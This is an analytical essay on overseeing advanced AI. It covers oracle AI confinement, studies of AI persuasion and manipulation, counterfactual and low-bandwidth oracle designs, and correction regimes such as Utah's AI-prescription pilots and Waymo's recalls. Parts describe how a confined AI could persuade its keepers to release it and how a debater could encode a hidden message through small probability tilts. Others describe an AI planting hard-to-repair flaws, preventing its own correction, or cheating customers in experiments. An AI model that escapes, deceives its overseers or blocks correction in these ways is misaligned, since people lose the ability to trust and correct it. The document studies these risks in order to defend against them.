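In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined how safe an oracle AI would be. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, such a system would gain power fastest through persuasion. It could offer its keepers a world without disease, play on their rivalries, and find the argument most likely to work on each of them. It could also give them a brilliant technology with a hidden trap, or become so useful that nobody dared to switch it off.

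The paper's evidence on persuasion comes from role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI. The other players could earn $10 by refusing to release him, but in three of the five games he persuaded them to do it. Five informal games are weak evidence about superintelligence, though they suggest that conversation alone can sometimes be enough to get an AI released.

The companion paper suggests several safeguards. The keepers could reset the oracle after each run, or allow it only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They could put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie would work only if all of them told the same one. They could also check a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has replied. If 1,000 sampled answers all proved true, the keepers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of its answers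 were false. This test works only for questions that people could eventually settle themselves, and it would miss a manipulative answer that was true.

Even so, the paper argues that an oracle is safer than an AI that acts freely, partly because people with opposing values could agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments that began in late 2025 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. After about eight hours of paid research, these debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more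 than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply lengths and speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

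False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how many of its claims were inaccurate. This counts against the first premise, because a reader who can't tell true claims from false ones is a poor checker. But the participants were members of the public in conversations of about 14 minutes, and an expert who can consult the sources should do better.

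The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. That would not help a ministry that had already sold its stockpile in the week it read the AI's answer.

AI can persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), conversations with an AI raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points, about as much as other conversations lowered it. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why such conversations can reduce belief. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, while one that had to argue without facts lowered it by only 3.8.

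Tracking people's opinions may also fail to show whether an AI has changed their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but its effects on opinions and behaviour were uncorrelated. An official could therefore report no change of opinion and still act differently.

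The danger looks much smaller in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Those effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote.

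One reason is that the subject seldom came up, and 40 percent of the stealth group never encountered it. But even those who did changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. An official who spends a week with a 400-page analysis of one decision is more like the people who had the open conversation.

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, so the results do not show how often an AI would try to manipulate people unprompted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often an AI tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

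### Warning the reader

A general warning may not be enough to protect readers. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its persuasive effect. But that AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so people had little reason to resist.

More specific warnings have worked better. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions with the help of an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or where to invest. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund, and achieved it 65.4 percent of the time. For some participants, a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and privately advised them when it suspected manipulation, but it could not block the adviser's messages. With a warden, the manipulative advisers succeeded 30.4 percent of the time.

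The warden also raised false alarms, which reduced honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. If giving in to manipulation and ignoring good advice are equally harmful, a warden is worth having only when more than about 20 percent of advisers are manipulative. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2.4 percent.

The warden was a weaker model than the adviser. In simulations where AI models replaced the human participants, manipulation succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. This is encouraging for people who need protection from a system more capable than any they trust, although single models predicted real participants' behavior poorly.

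In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat window that highlights manipulative language and names the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Among 488 people taking advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, those who saw these notes shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78 percent less than those who did not.

Even after a warning, readers must still resist bad advice, and a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than any of these advisers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore looked for designs that would be safe even if nobody could resist. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it.

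### The counterfactual oracle

Their first design rewards the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Each time people ask a question, chance decides whether there will be an "erasure", which might happen one time in a hundred. In an erasure the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and the system shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

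R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. With the rule S = −(F − o)², for example, the best answer is the average value the oracle expects F to have. Because only erasures count, this is the average for a world in which nobody sees the forecast.

Suppose the ministry asks how many of the country's 1,000 pharmacies will run out of an antibiotic next month. If it publishes a low forecast or none, either 40 or 60 will run out, with equal probability. If it publishes a forecast of 600, patients will rush to stock up and about 600 pharmacies will run out. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy could answer 50 or 600 and be roughly right either way, so it could choose the outcome that served some other purpose.

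The counterfactual oracle has no such choice, because nobody rushes to the pharmacies when its answer is erased. The answer 50 would then miss by 10 and score −100, while 600 would score about −302,600 on average. Only one episode in a hundred counts, so the expected rewards are −1 and about −3,026. A message designed to talk the official into releasing the oracle would also score badly if erased, and would earn nothing if the official read it.

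In this example the forecast of 50 remains accurate after publication because it alarms nobody, but publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the network's prediction became public, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero in the erasures but not in the other episodes. The network had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody heard its prediction, which may not be what investors want to know.

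The design doesn't work for questions whose answers can be scored only after people use them. If the ministry asks for a new vaccine, then in an erasure nobody sees the AI's answer, so nobody makes or tests the vaccine. The ministry could ask whether an existing treatment works, but only if doctors would also test the treatment after an erasure. An automatic system also can't score an answer about whether a pension law is fair.

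Each erasure also leaves the ministry without an answer. It can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In the second design people do read the answer, but the oracle has to choose it from a short list. Suppose the ministry has 16 vaccine candidates and can afford to test two. The oracle may reply only with a number from 1 to 16, which conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, as much as four yes-or-no answers. If English carries roughly one bit per letter and a page has 2,000 letters, the 400-page analysis conveys about 800,000 bits.

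With four bits, an oracle trying to escape can only steer the ministry to whichever of 16 candidates suits it best. The ministry is safe if it could tolerate testing any of them.

The oracle also needs a reason to choose well. If it picks candidate 11, the ministry could test that candidate alongside one chosen at random and reward the oracle for the difference. If candidate 11 protected 85 percent of volunteers and the other protected 60 percent, the reward would be 25. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest such comparisons for choosing research projects, and note that people could judge the results subjectively. The design can therefore handle some questions for which nobody can write a specification.

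The four-bit limit applies to a single question. Over 100 questions the oracle could convey 400 bits, so answers that are each harmless might add up to a dangerous message. The oracle's objective must therefore include only the reward for its current answer. Two oracles can create the same problem. If the ministry considers five bits safe but has 1,024 possible answers, it might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, and each could supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, the ministry must check and reward the first half before it asks for the second.

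Some questions are unsuitable because naming an answer helps make it true. Suppose the oracle must predict which of 16 companies' shares will rise most, and naming a share adds 2 percentage points to its rise. The oracle can make the runner-up win by naming it if the best share would otherwise have led by 1 point, but not if it would have led by 3. Asking which bank will fail first is worse, because naming a bank could start a run that makes it fail.

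The design also can't find an answer that nobody has listed, such as a new vaccine. The ministry could have another AI propose the 16 candidates, but officials would then have to read and judge that AI's descriptions.

Neither design removes information hazards. The counterfactual oracle earns the same reward for a dangerous truth as for a harmless one, and a single "yes" might confirm to an attacker that a certain mutation makes a virus more infectious. The counterfactual oracle is safe only if its sole goal is to maximize its reward, whereas restricting the oracle to a list of 16 harmless answers protects the ministry on a single question regardless of the oracle's goals.

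### True statements with a hidden purpose

There are usually many accurate things an AI could say, and it can influence people by choosing among them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* described a safe oracle as one that stays confined and answers accurately, but such an oracle could still influence people this way. In an AI debate, an opponent can expose false claims but may have no reason to object to true ones that serve another purpose.

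Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who has to argue, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. The debater could favour evidence that also suggests maintenance was neglected. The judge would then reach the right verdict but might also blame the maintenance company, although nobody had debated who was at fault.

They prove a related result for a debate about a long calculation that involves chance. At each step, one debater states the probability that the next digit is a 1, and the opponent may challenge it. The opponent and the judge can only estimate the true probability from samples, so they have to tolerate small errors. The first debater can therefore send a hidden yes or no by stating each probability slightly too high for yes or slightly too low for no.

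If the tilt is Δ and the calculation has T steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the whole message has been revealed. In this protocol, a tilt of 0.0004 leaves the debater's chance of winning almost unchanged. Suppose there are 6.25 million steps, each with an even chance of a 1. The tilt changes the expected number of 1s from 3,125,000 to 3,127,500 for yes or 3,122,500 for no. The count typically varies by about 1,250 by chance, so anyone who counted the 1s could read the message correctly about 98 percent of the time.

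Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a persistent drift over many steps. Checking 100 steps together can detect a tilt about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step. However, the judge has to do more work, and smaller tilts can still go undetected.

The theorem concerns what a transcript reveals, and the paper does not test what human judges conclude from one. A debater using ordinary language has much more freedom than a tilt of 0.0004 allows, because it can choose which facts to mention, in what order and with what emphasis. None of the proposed checks on numerical drift would catch a debater that kept returning to the bridge's missed inspections.

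### Checking without reading

Some AI outputs can be checked without anyone reading them. Lean's kernel checked all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and flattery or threats in the text could not have influenced it. Mathematicians had to learn only one bit, that the proof had passed. A machine-checked theorem is therefore like an answer from a very low-bandwidth oracle, except that people can rely on the checker instead of the oracle to establish that it is true.

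This reply works against manipulation of the checker, as long as people write the specification themselves. It is less complete for programs, because people use them and see what they produce. Holland and colleagues describe a program that searches a list for a marked item and may return any one of them. If it looks slightly more often in one half of the list, it will return more items from that half. Every result is correct, but the pattern of results can carry a message. The user could prevent this by requiring the first marked item, which leaves only one correct answer, but few specifications for large programs are that strict.

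Machine checking does not help with information hazards. A program that breaks a widely used cipher could pass every check, and criminals who merely heard that it exists would learn that searching for one is worthwhile. People have to decide whether an answer is safe to know before they ask for it. A computer also cannot prove from axioms how depositors will react to a forecast about their bank.

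The reply therefore establishes the first premise for theorems and tightly specified programs, when the result is safe to know. Most plans, laws and research papers still need a reader, so for them the premise holds only to the extent that the reader can resist a skilful text. But officials may be able to reduce how much persuasive text they read. The critic that found the mistake in the stockpile analysis could report only a page number, which conveys less than nine bits for a 400-page document, and an official could check the figures on that page against their sources.

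## Outputs whose quality shows only years later

Some outputs do no harm when people read them and pass every available test, but still turn out badly after years of use. The US Constitution of 1787 gave each presidential elector two votes, with no way to mark which was for president and which for vice president. The rule caused little trouble until organised parties appeared. In 1800, twelve years after ratification, Thomas Jefferson tied with his own running mate, Aaron Burr, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. School curricula, drugs that people take for decades and financial rules can also fail slowly. For example, a rule on how much capital banks must hold may look sound for as long as house prices rise.

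Withdrawn medicines give one measure of how long a flaw can go unnoticed after an output is adopted. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs withdrawn by regulators or manufacturers. The median time from launch to the first report of the harmful reaction was eight years, or four years for drugs launched after 1960. These figures probably understate the delay because they leave out every drug whose harm nobody has noticed yet. The withdrawals also end in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if its harm came to light within eight years.

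Flaws discovered late are also common. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. For 32 percent of them, the agency later issued a safety notice or its most serious kind of warning, or the drug was withdrawn for safety reasons. Only three were withdrawn, so doctors could usually manage the problem once they knew about it.

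### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when buyers learn their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only in use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as respective examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn. After a car repair, for instance, the owner often can't tell whether the work was necessary.

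AI outputs fall into the same groups. A formal proof is a search good, because Lean can check it before anyone relies on it. A program that draws up nurses' rotas is an experience good, because the hospital will know within weeks if the program leaves night shifts empty. A reading curriculum is also an experience good, but its quality takes years to show, and the children taught with it can't repeat their schooling. Advice to close a border may be a credence good. If the epidemic stays small, people may never know whether the closure prevented a large one or ruined businesses needlessly. Some conceptual research is just as hard to judge.

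Sellers can exploit buyers who cannot judge what they get. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments in which each customer had either a small or a large problem, and only the expert knew which. The expert could use a cheap treatment that solved small problems or an expensive one that solved both. Language models in the expert's role consistently planned to cheat, though less so when Erlei gave them a goal that included other people's welfare. When models played both expert and customer, no deal succeeded unless the expert was liable for solving the problem.

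Liability works in this game because customers learn immediately whether the treatment succeeded. A school system can't hold anyone liable for a bad curriculum until the damage shows, and by then the supplier may no longer exist.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Long delays matter more when it is hard to change course after a flaw appears. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that this is usually the case with technology. While a technology is new, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

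Collingridge's example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict air pollution or the problems of leaded petrol. Now the effects are obvious, but change is hard because so many other things depend on cars. A curriculum becomes entrenched in a similar way, as publishers write textbooks for it, examiners set papers on it and colleges train teachers to use it.

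Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that even this advice requires foresight, since nobody in 1908 could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of petrol cars. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that experience with similar decisions may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes.

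This is reassuring for an AI-written curriculum that resembles existing ones, but less so for a superintelligence's most original designs, which would be the least like anything people had tried and might also be the most valuable.

### How many outputs are in use before the first warning

If people adopt r outputs of one kind each year, and a flaw takes D years to appear, they will have adopted about r × D outputs before the first warning. At 1,000 a year and a delay of eight years, that is 8,000. If 2 percent have the flaw, 160 flawed outputs will be in use before anyone has a reason to look for them.

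AI can raise r without shortening D. Children who learn from AI-written textbooks, for example, still take just as long to grow up. The table shows how many outputs people adopt before the first warning.

| Outputs adopted | 2-year delay | 4-year delay | 8-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 a year | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 in the first year, doubling every year | 3,000 | 15,000 | 255,000 |

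Governments have started to speed up such work. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Complex rules can take months or years to write, but the department's general counsel wanted them to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for review, in 30 days. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for a first version, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." If a rule used to take a year, the same staff could now draft twelve in that time, but any leak caused by a weak gas pipeline standard would still take as long to appear.

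Repealing a rule can also have delayed effects, since an accident the rule used to prevent may not happen for years. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations.

Faster adoption can shorten the delay before a warning if the flaw shows up rarely rather than slowly. Suppose people adopt r outputs a year, and each output in use has the same small chance, h, of revealing the flaw in any given year. After t years, the outputs have been in use for a combined total of about rt²/2 years. The first warning typically comes when this total reaches 1/h, by which time people have adopted about √(2r/h) outputs. If the warning comes after eight years at 1,000 outputs a year, h is 1/32,000. At 10,000 a year,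 the warning for the same flaw would come after about two and a half years, with roughly 25,000 outputs in use, compared with 80,000 if it still took eight years.

This gain disappears if the flaw always takes eight years to develop, as with a drug that slowly damages the liver, or if the same event exposes the flaw in every output. For example, if ten thousand banking rules all fail only when house prices crash, watching all of them reveals the flaw no sooner than watching one.

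### When an early proxy misleads

When a result takes years to appear, people usually rely on a proxy, something they can measure early and expect to predict that result. Schools use end-of-year test scores, and vaccine researchers measure antibodies. One of the best-known failures of this approach involved drugs for heart attack survivors.

A damaged heart often produces extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled, and because they can develop into a chaotic rhythm that kills. Doctors also knew that patients with many extra beats were at greater risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppressed the beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

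The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this expectation. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned each of these patients, all of whom had passed the proxy test, to that drug or a placebo. By March 1989, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

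NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers later tested the third drug, moricizine, on its own. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they also stopped that trial, in 1992, because more patients were dying on the drug.

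The Heart Rhythm Society's summary, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. But fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for milder side effects would have had no warning.

Ordinary medical practice would not have revealed the harm either. At these rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The drugs were therefore a credence good for that doctor. The trial revealed the harm by comparing two large groups and counting deaths instead of extra heartbeats.

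An AI that searched for drugs with the best proxy score could make such failures more likely, just as training a model against a lenient checker can.

Proxies can also mislead in education. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families in Tennessee who had applied to oversubscribed preschool classes, which offered places at random. Among the children the researchers tested themselves, those who attended were ahead at the end of the preschool year, but most of the advantage had gone a year later. From third to sixth grade, the children who had been offered places did worse than the others on state tests, with the largest gap in sixth grade.

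The programme serves more than 18,000 children a year. At that rate, over 140,000 had attended by the time the first children in the study finished sixth grade. Durkin and colleagues studied only one state's programme, and other preschools may do better, but anyone who stopped evaluating this one after the first year would have judged it a success.

Some proxies predict later results, but finding out which ones requires at least one long trial that measures both the proxy and the later result. The findings may not apply to a new kind of output.

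### Staged adoption, forecasts and simulation

People can reduce their exposure to a flaw that takes eight years to appear by starting small. If they adopt 50 outputs a year, 400 will be in use when the flaw appears, compared with 8,000 if they adopt 1,000 a year. However, everyone else has to wait eight years for outputs that may be excellent. A two-year trial would shorten the wait but would not reveal the flaw.

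Results from a small trial can also fail to hold in a large programme. Hopes for state preschools rested largely on two early projects with lasting benefits, but those projects were small and intensive, and served very disadvantaged children with few good alternatives.

The FDA uses a form of staged adoption called accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on a proxy measure while further trials continue. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 33 later gained full approval, 11 left the market and 8 kept their provisional status. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of the drugs, with a median time to the first action of 2.2 years. The process therefore does sort drugs, but patients take them while it is still under way.

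Forecasts cost less than trials and don't delay anyone, but it takes eight years to find out whether a forecaster is good at eight-year questions. A good record on one-year questions is only another proxy for that skill. Researchers could test an AI on past decisions whose results are now known, but its training data may include those results.

A simulation can run through decades in minutes, and it is good at finding flaws that follow from the rules. Anyone who had acted out a presidential election with two disciplined parties would soon have discovered that it could end in a tie, as it did in 1800. But a simulation contains only the causes its builders put into it. In 1991, the heart researchers still could not explain the extra deaths. A simulated heart based on the accepted theory would probably have predicted that the drugs saved lives.

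### How far a slow output resembles a governing policy

With a slow output, people can do everything the first premise of the asymmetry argument requires and still learn little about its long-term quality, which matters most. For example, they can read a proposed constitution, debate it and vote it down. But if they adopt it, it will apply to situations nobody has imagined, and they will have organised their lives around it before they can judge it. In these respects it resembles a governing policy, so people have reason to want stronger guarantees for it than for a nurses' rota.

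A governing AI would differ from a drug in what happens after approval. Flecainide was the same molecule in 1989 as in 1985, and it was just as dangerous whether or not anyone was counting deaths. Researchers could give it to some patients and not to others, and what they learned applied to every later dose. A governing AI would keep choosing new actions, and its choices could depend on who was watching. Researchers would also have no second world without the AI for comparison.

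A constitution is a harder case than a drug because officeholders can use its rules to protect themselves. The US Constitution is difficult to amend, but everyone could read the obstacles in 1787, and the text could not add new ones when its critics gained support. Americans corrected its rule on electors' votes in 1804. A governing AI could anticipate such a correction and act to prevent it.

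## Checking before use and correcting afterwards

Americans approved the rule on electors' votes before using it and corrected it later. Checking before use means evaluating something while people can still reject it without harm. Correcting afterwards means noticing, stopping and repairing the harm it does once it is in use. These are separate ways to limit harm, and as the table shows, either can exist without the other.

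| | People can correct it afterwards | People cannot correct it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checked before use | A hospital tests a new rota program and keeps the old one ready | After years of study, a health agency releases mosquitoes with a gene that spreads through the wild population |
| Not checked before use | A stranger edits a Wikipedia article, and any reader can restore the old version | An official lets a military secret slip on live television |

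Wikipedia relies mostly on correction, because a bad edit usually does little harm before someone removes it. The agency with the mosquitoes has to rely almost entirely on checking beforehand.

Correction needs four things:

1. Someone notices the harm. A doctor with 20 heart patients could not have noticed that flecainide was killing some of them.
2. Someone traces the harm to its cause. If nurses start leaving a country's hospitals, an AI's pay policy might be to blame, but so might better wages abroad.
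3. People can reverse the harm, or at least stop it from growing. Withdrawing a drug protects future patients but does nothing for those who have died.
4. Someone still has the power to act, and the will to use it. A minister who campaigned for a failing scheme may keep it going.

### How much harm gets past both

A simple model combines the two. Let p be the chance that an output has a serious flaw, and H the harm the flaw would do if nobody ever dealt with it. Let c be the share of flaws that people catch before use, and r the share of the harm that they later repair or prevent. Then

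expected harm = pH(1 − c)(1 − r).

Suppose a health agency adopts an AI-written guide to children's medicine doses. There is a 10 percent chance that the guide has a serious flaw, which would injure 1,000 children if nobody fixed it. With no checking or correction, the agency should expect 100 injuries. If reviewers catch 90 percent of flaws before the guide is used, the figure falls to 10. If later correction also prevents 80 percent of the harm from the flaws they miss, it falls to 2.

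In this model, checking and correction can replace each other. An agency that skipped the review could still limit injuries to 2 by preventing 98 percent of the harm afterwards. By the same reasoning, people might not need to check a governing AI beforehand if they were good enough at correcting it.

But multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if the flaws the check misses are as easy to repair as the ones it catches. Suppose the guide could have an obvious flaw, such as a misplaced decimal point, or a hidden one, such as a dose that slowly damages the kidneys. The averages in the last row are the same as before.

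| Kind of flaw | Chance | Caught before use | Harm repaired later | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 8% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| Hidden | 2% | 50% | 20% | 8 |
| Both, using the averages | 10% | 90% | 80% | 2 |

The agency should expect 8 injuries, four times what the averages suggest, because only hidden flaws get past the reviewers and the agency is bad at repairing those. To use the formula safely, the agency would have to estimate r from flaws that escaped earlier reviews. With r = 0.2, the formula gives 8.

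Flaws that escape review are often hard to repair because the feature that hides them from reviewers also makes them hard to correct later. For example, if a drug damages the kidneys slowly, the damage does not show up in a short trial, and years later doctors may blame it on something else. An AI that planted a flaw on purpose would look for one with this feature. Other flaws are hard to foresee but obvious once they occur, and correction works better for these than it does on average.

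### Prescriptions in Utah

In 2026 Utah let the company Nolla Health use an AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The one-year pilot moves in three stages from checking prescriptions before use to correcting them afterwards, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week.

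Acne is a good place to try this. The AI can only choose among treatment pathways approved in advance. It offers creams and gels but no pills, and it does not treat severe cases. A patient whose skin reacts badly will usually notice and can stop the treatment.

Sampling still delays correction. If the AI started choosing the wrong treatment for one patient in a hundred, a weekly sample of 50 patients would include a mistake in only about 40 percent of weeks.

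Utah sets numerical targets for another company, Legion, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 decisions, which they review before the prescriptions go out, and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. An AI whose decisions doctors would reject 3 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second. The later review is more informative because it covers more cases, but by the end of it such an AI would have given about 30 patients a prescription that a doctor would have refused.

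An earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, also renews prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension, warning that patients might stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". This kind of harm is hard to correct because patients on a second-best blood pressure pill may feel well, and a reviewer checking a single renewal sees only a drug that the patient already takes.

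Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state replied the next day, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme continued. Whether or not the board was right about the risk, its members were the people best placed to notice harm, and they could only recommend a suspension, not order one.

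The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) complained to the state that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in several such pilots. This is largely by design, since an AI saves doctors little time if they must approve everything it does.

Christiano made the same point about genies in his exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital. He argued that an AI that needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. If an AI usually predicted people's orders instead of asking for them, he expected its wrong predictions to cause mostly passing mistakes. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful search for plans that people would approve might find a fatal one that they approved by mistake. In the model's terms, he expected the flaws that escape the check to include some that nobody can repair. Christiano accepted that something could go wrong if an AI optimised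 its plans to avoid objections, but thought that designers should never let an AI do this.

As another safeguard, permission for Utah's pilots expires. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust the rules for a product only "for a limited, supervised period", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Nolla's pilot ends on 5 October 2027. An end date makes correction depend less on officials' willingness to act, because the programme stops unless they continue it.

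### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, can correct mistakes unusually easily because it owns all its cars. It can restrict them or change their software without waiting for customers to visit a garage. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. The company changed its operations the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

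Freeway construction zones proved harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and found that the software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. It began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways on 25 June.

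The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

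An earlier repair may also have failed. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes started moving again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company said it had updated every affected car by November. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the known incidents happened after that, and that the regulator is investigating whether the update was adequate.

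In these cases Waymo could stop the dangerous behaviour on freeways quickly, but repairing the cause was much harder. A repair may itself be flawed, and Waymo released its June update before anyone knew that it would not be enough. In response, California wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

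The repeated attempts were tolerable partly because the failures were visible and the damage was small. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed freeway lanes, though a collision did precede another November recall, about officers directing traffic by hand. Stopping freeway trips also caused little disruption, because the taxis could keep using city streets, where Waymo says they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and passengers in a hurry could hire a human driver. If people suspended an AI that governed the world, they would need another government ready to take over the same day.

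### Removing bad rulers

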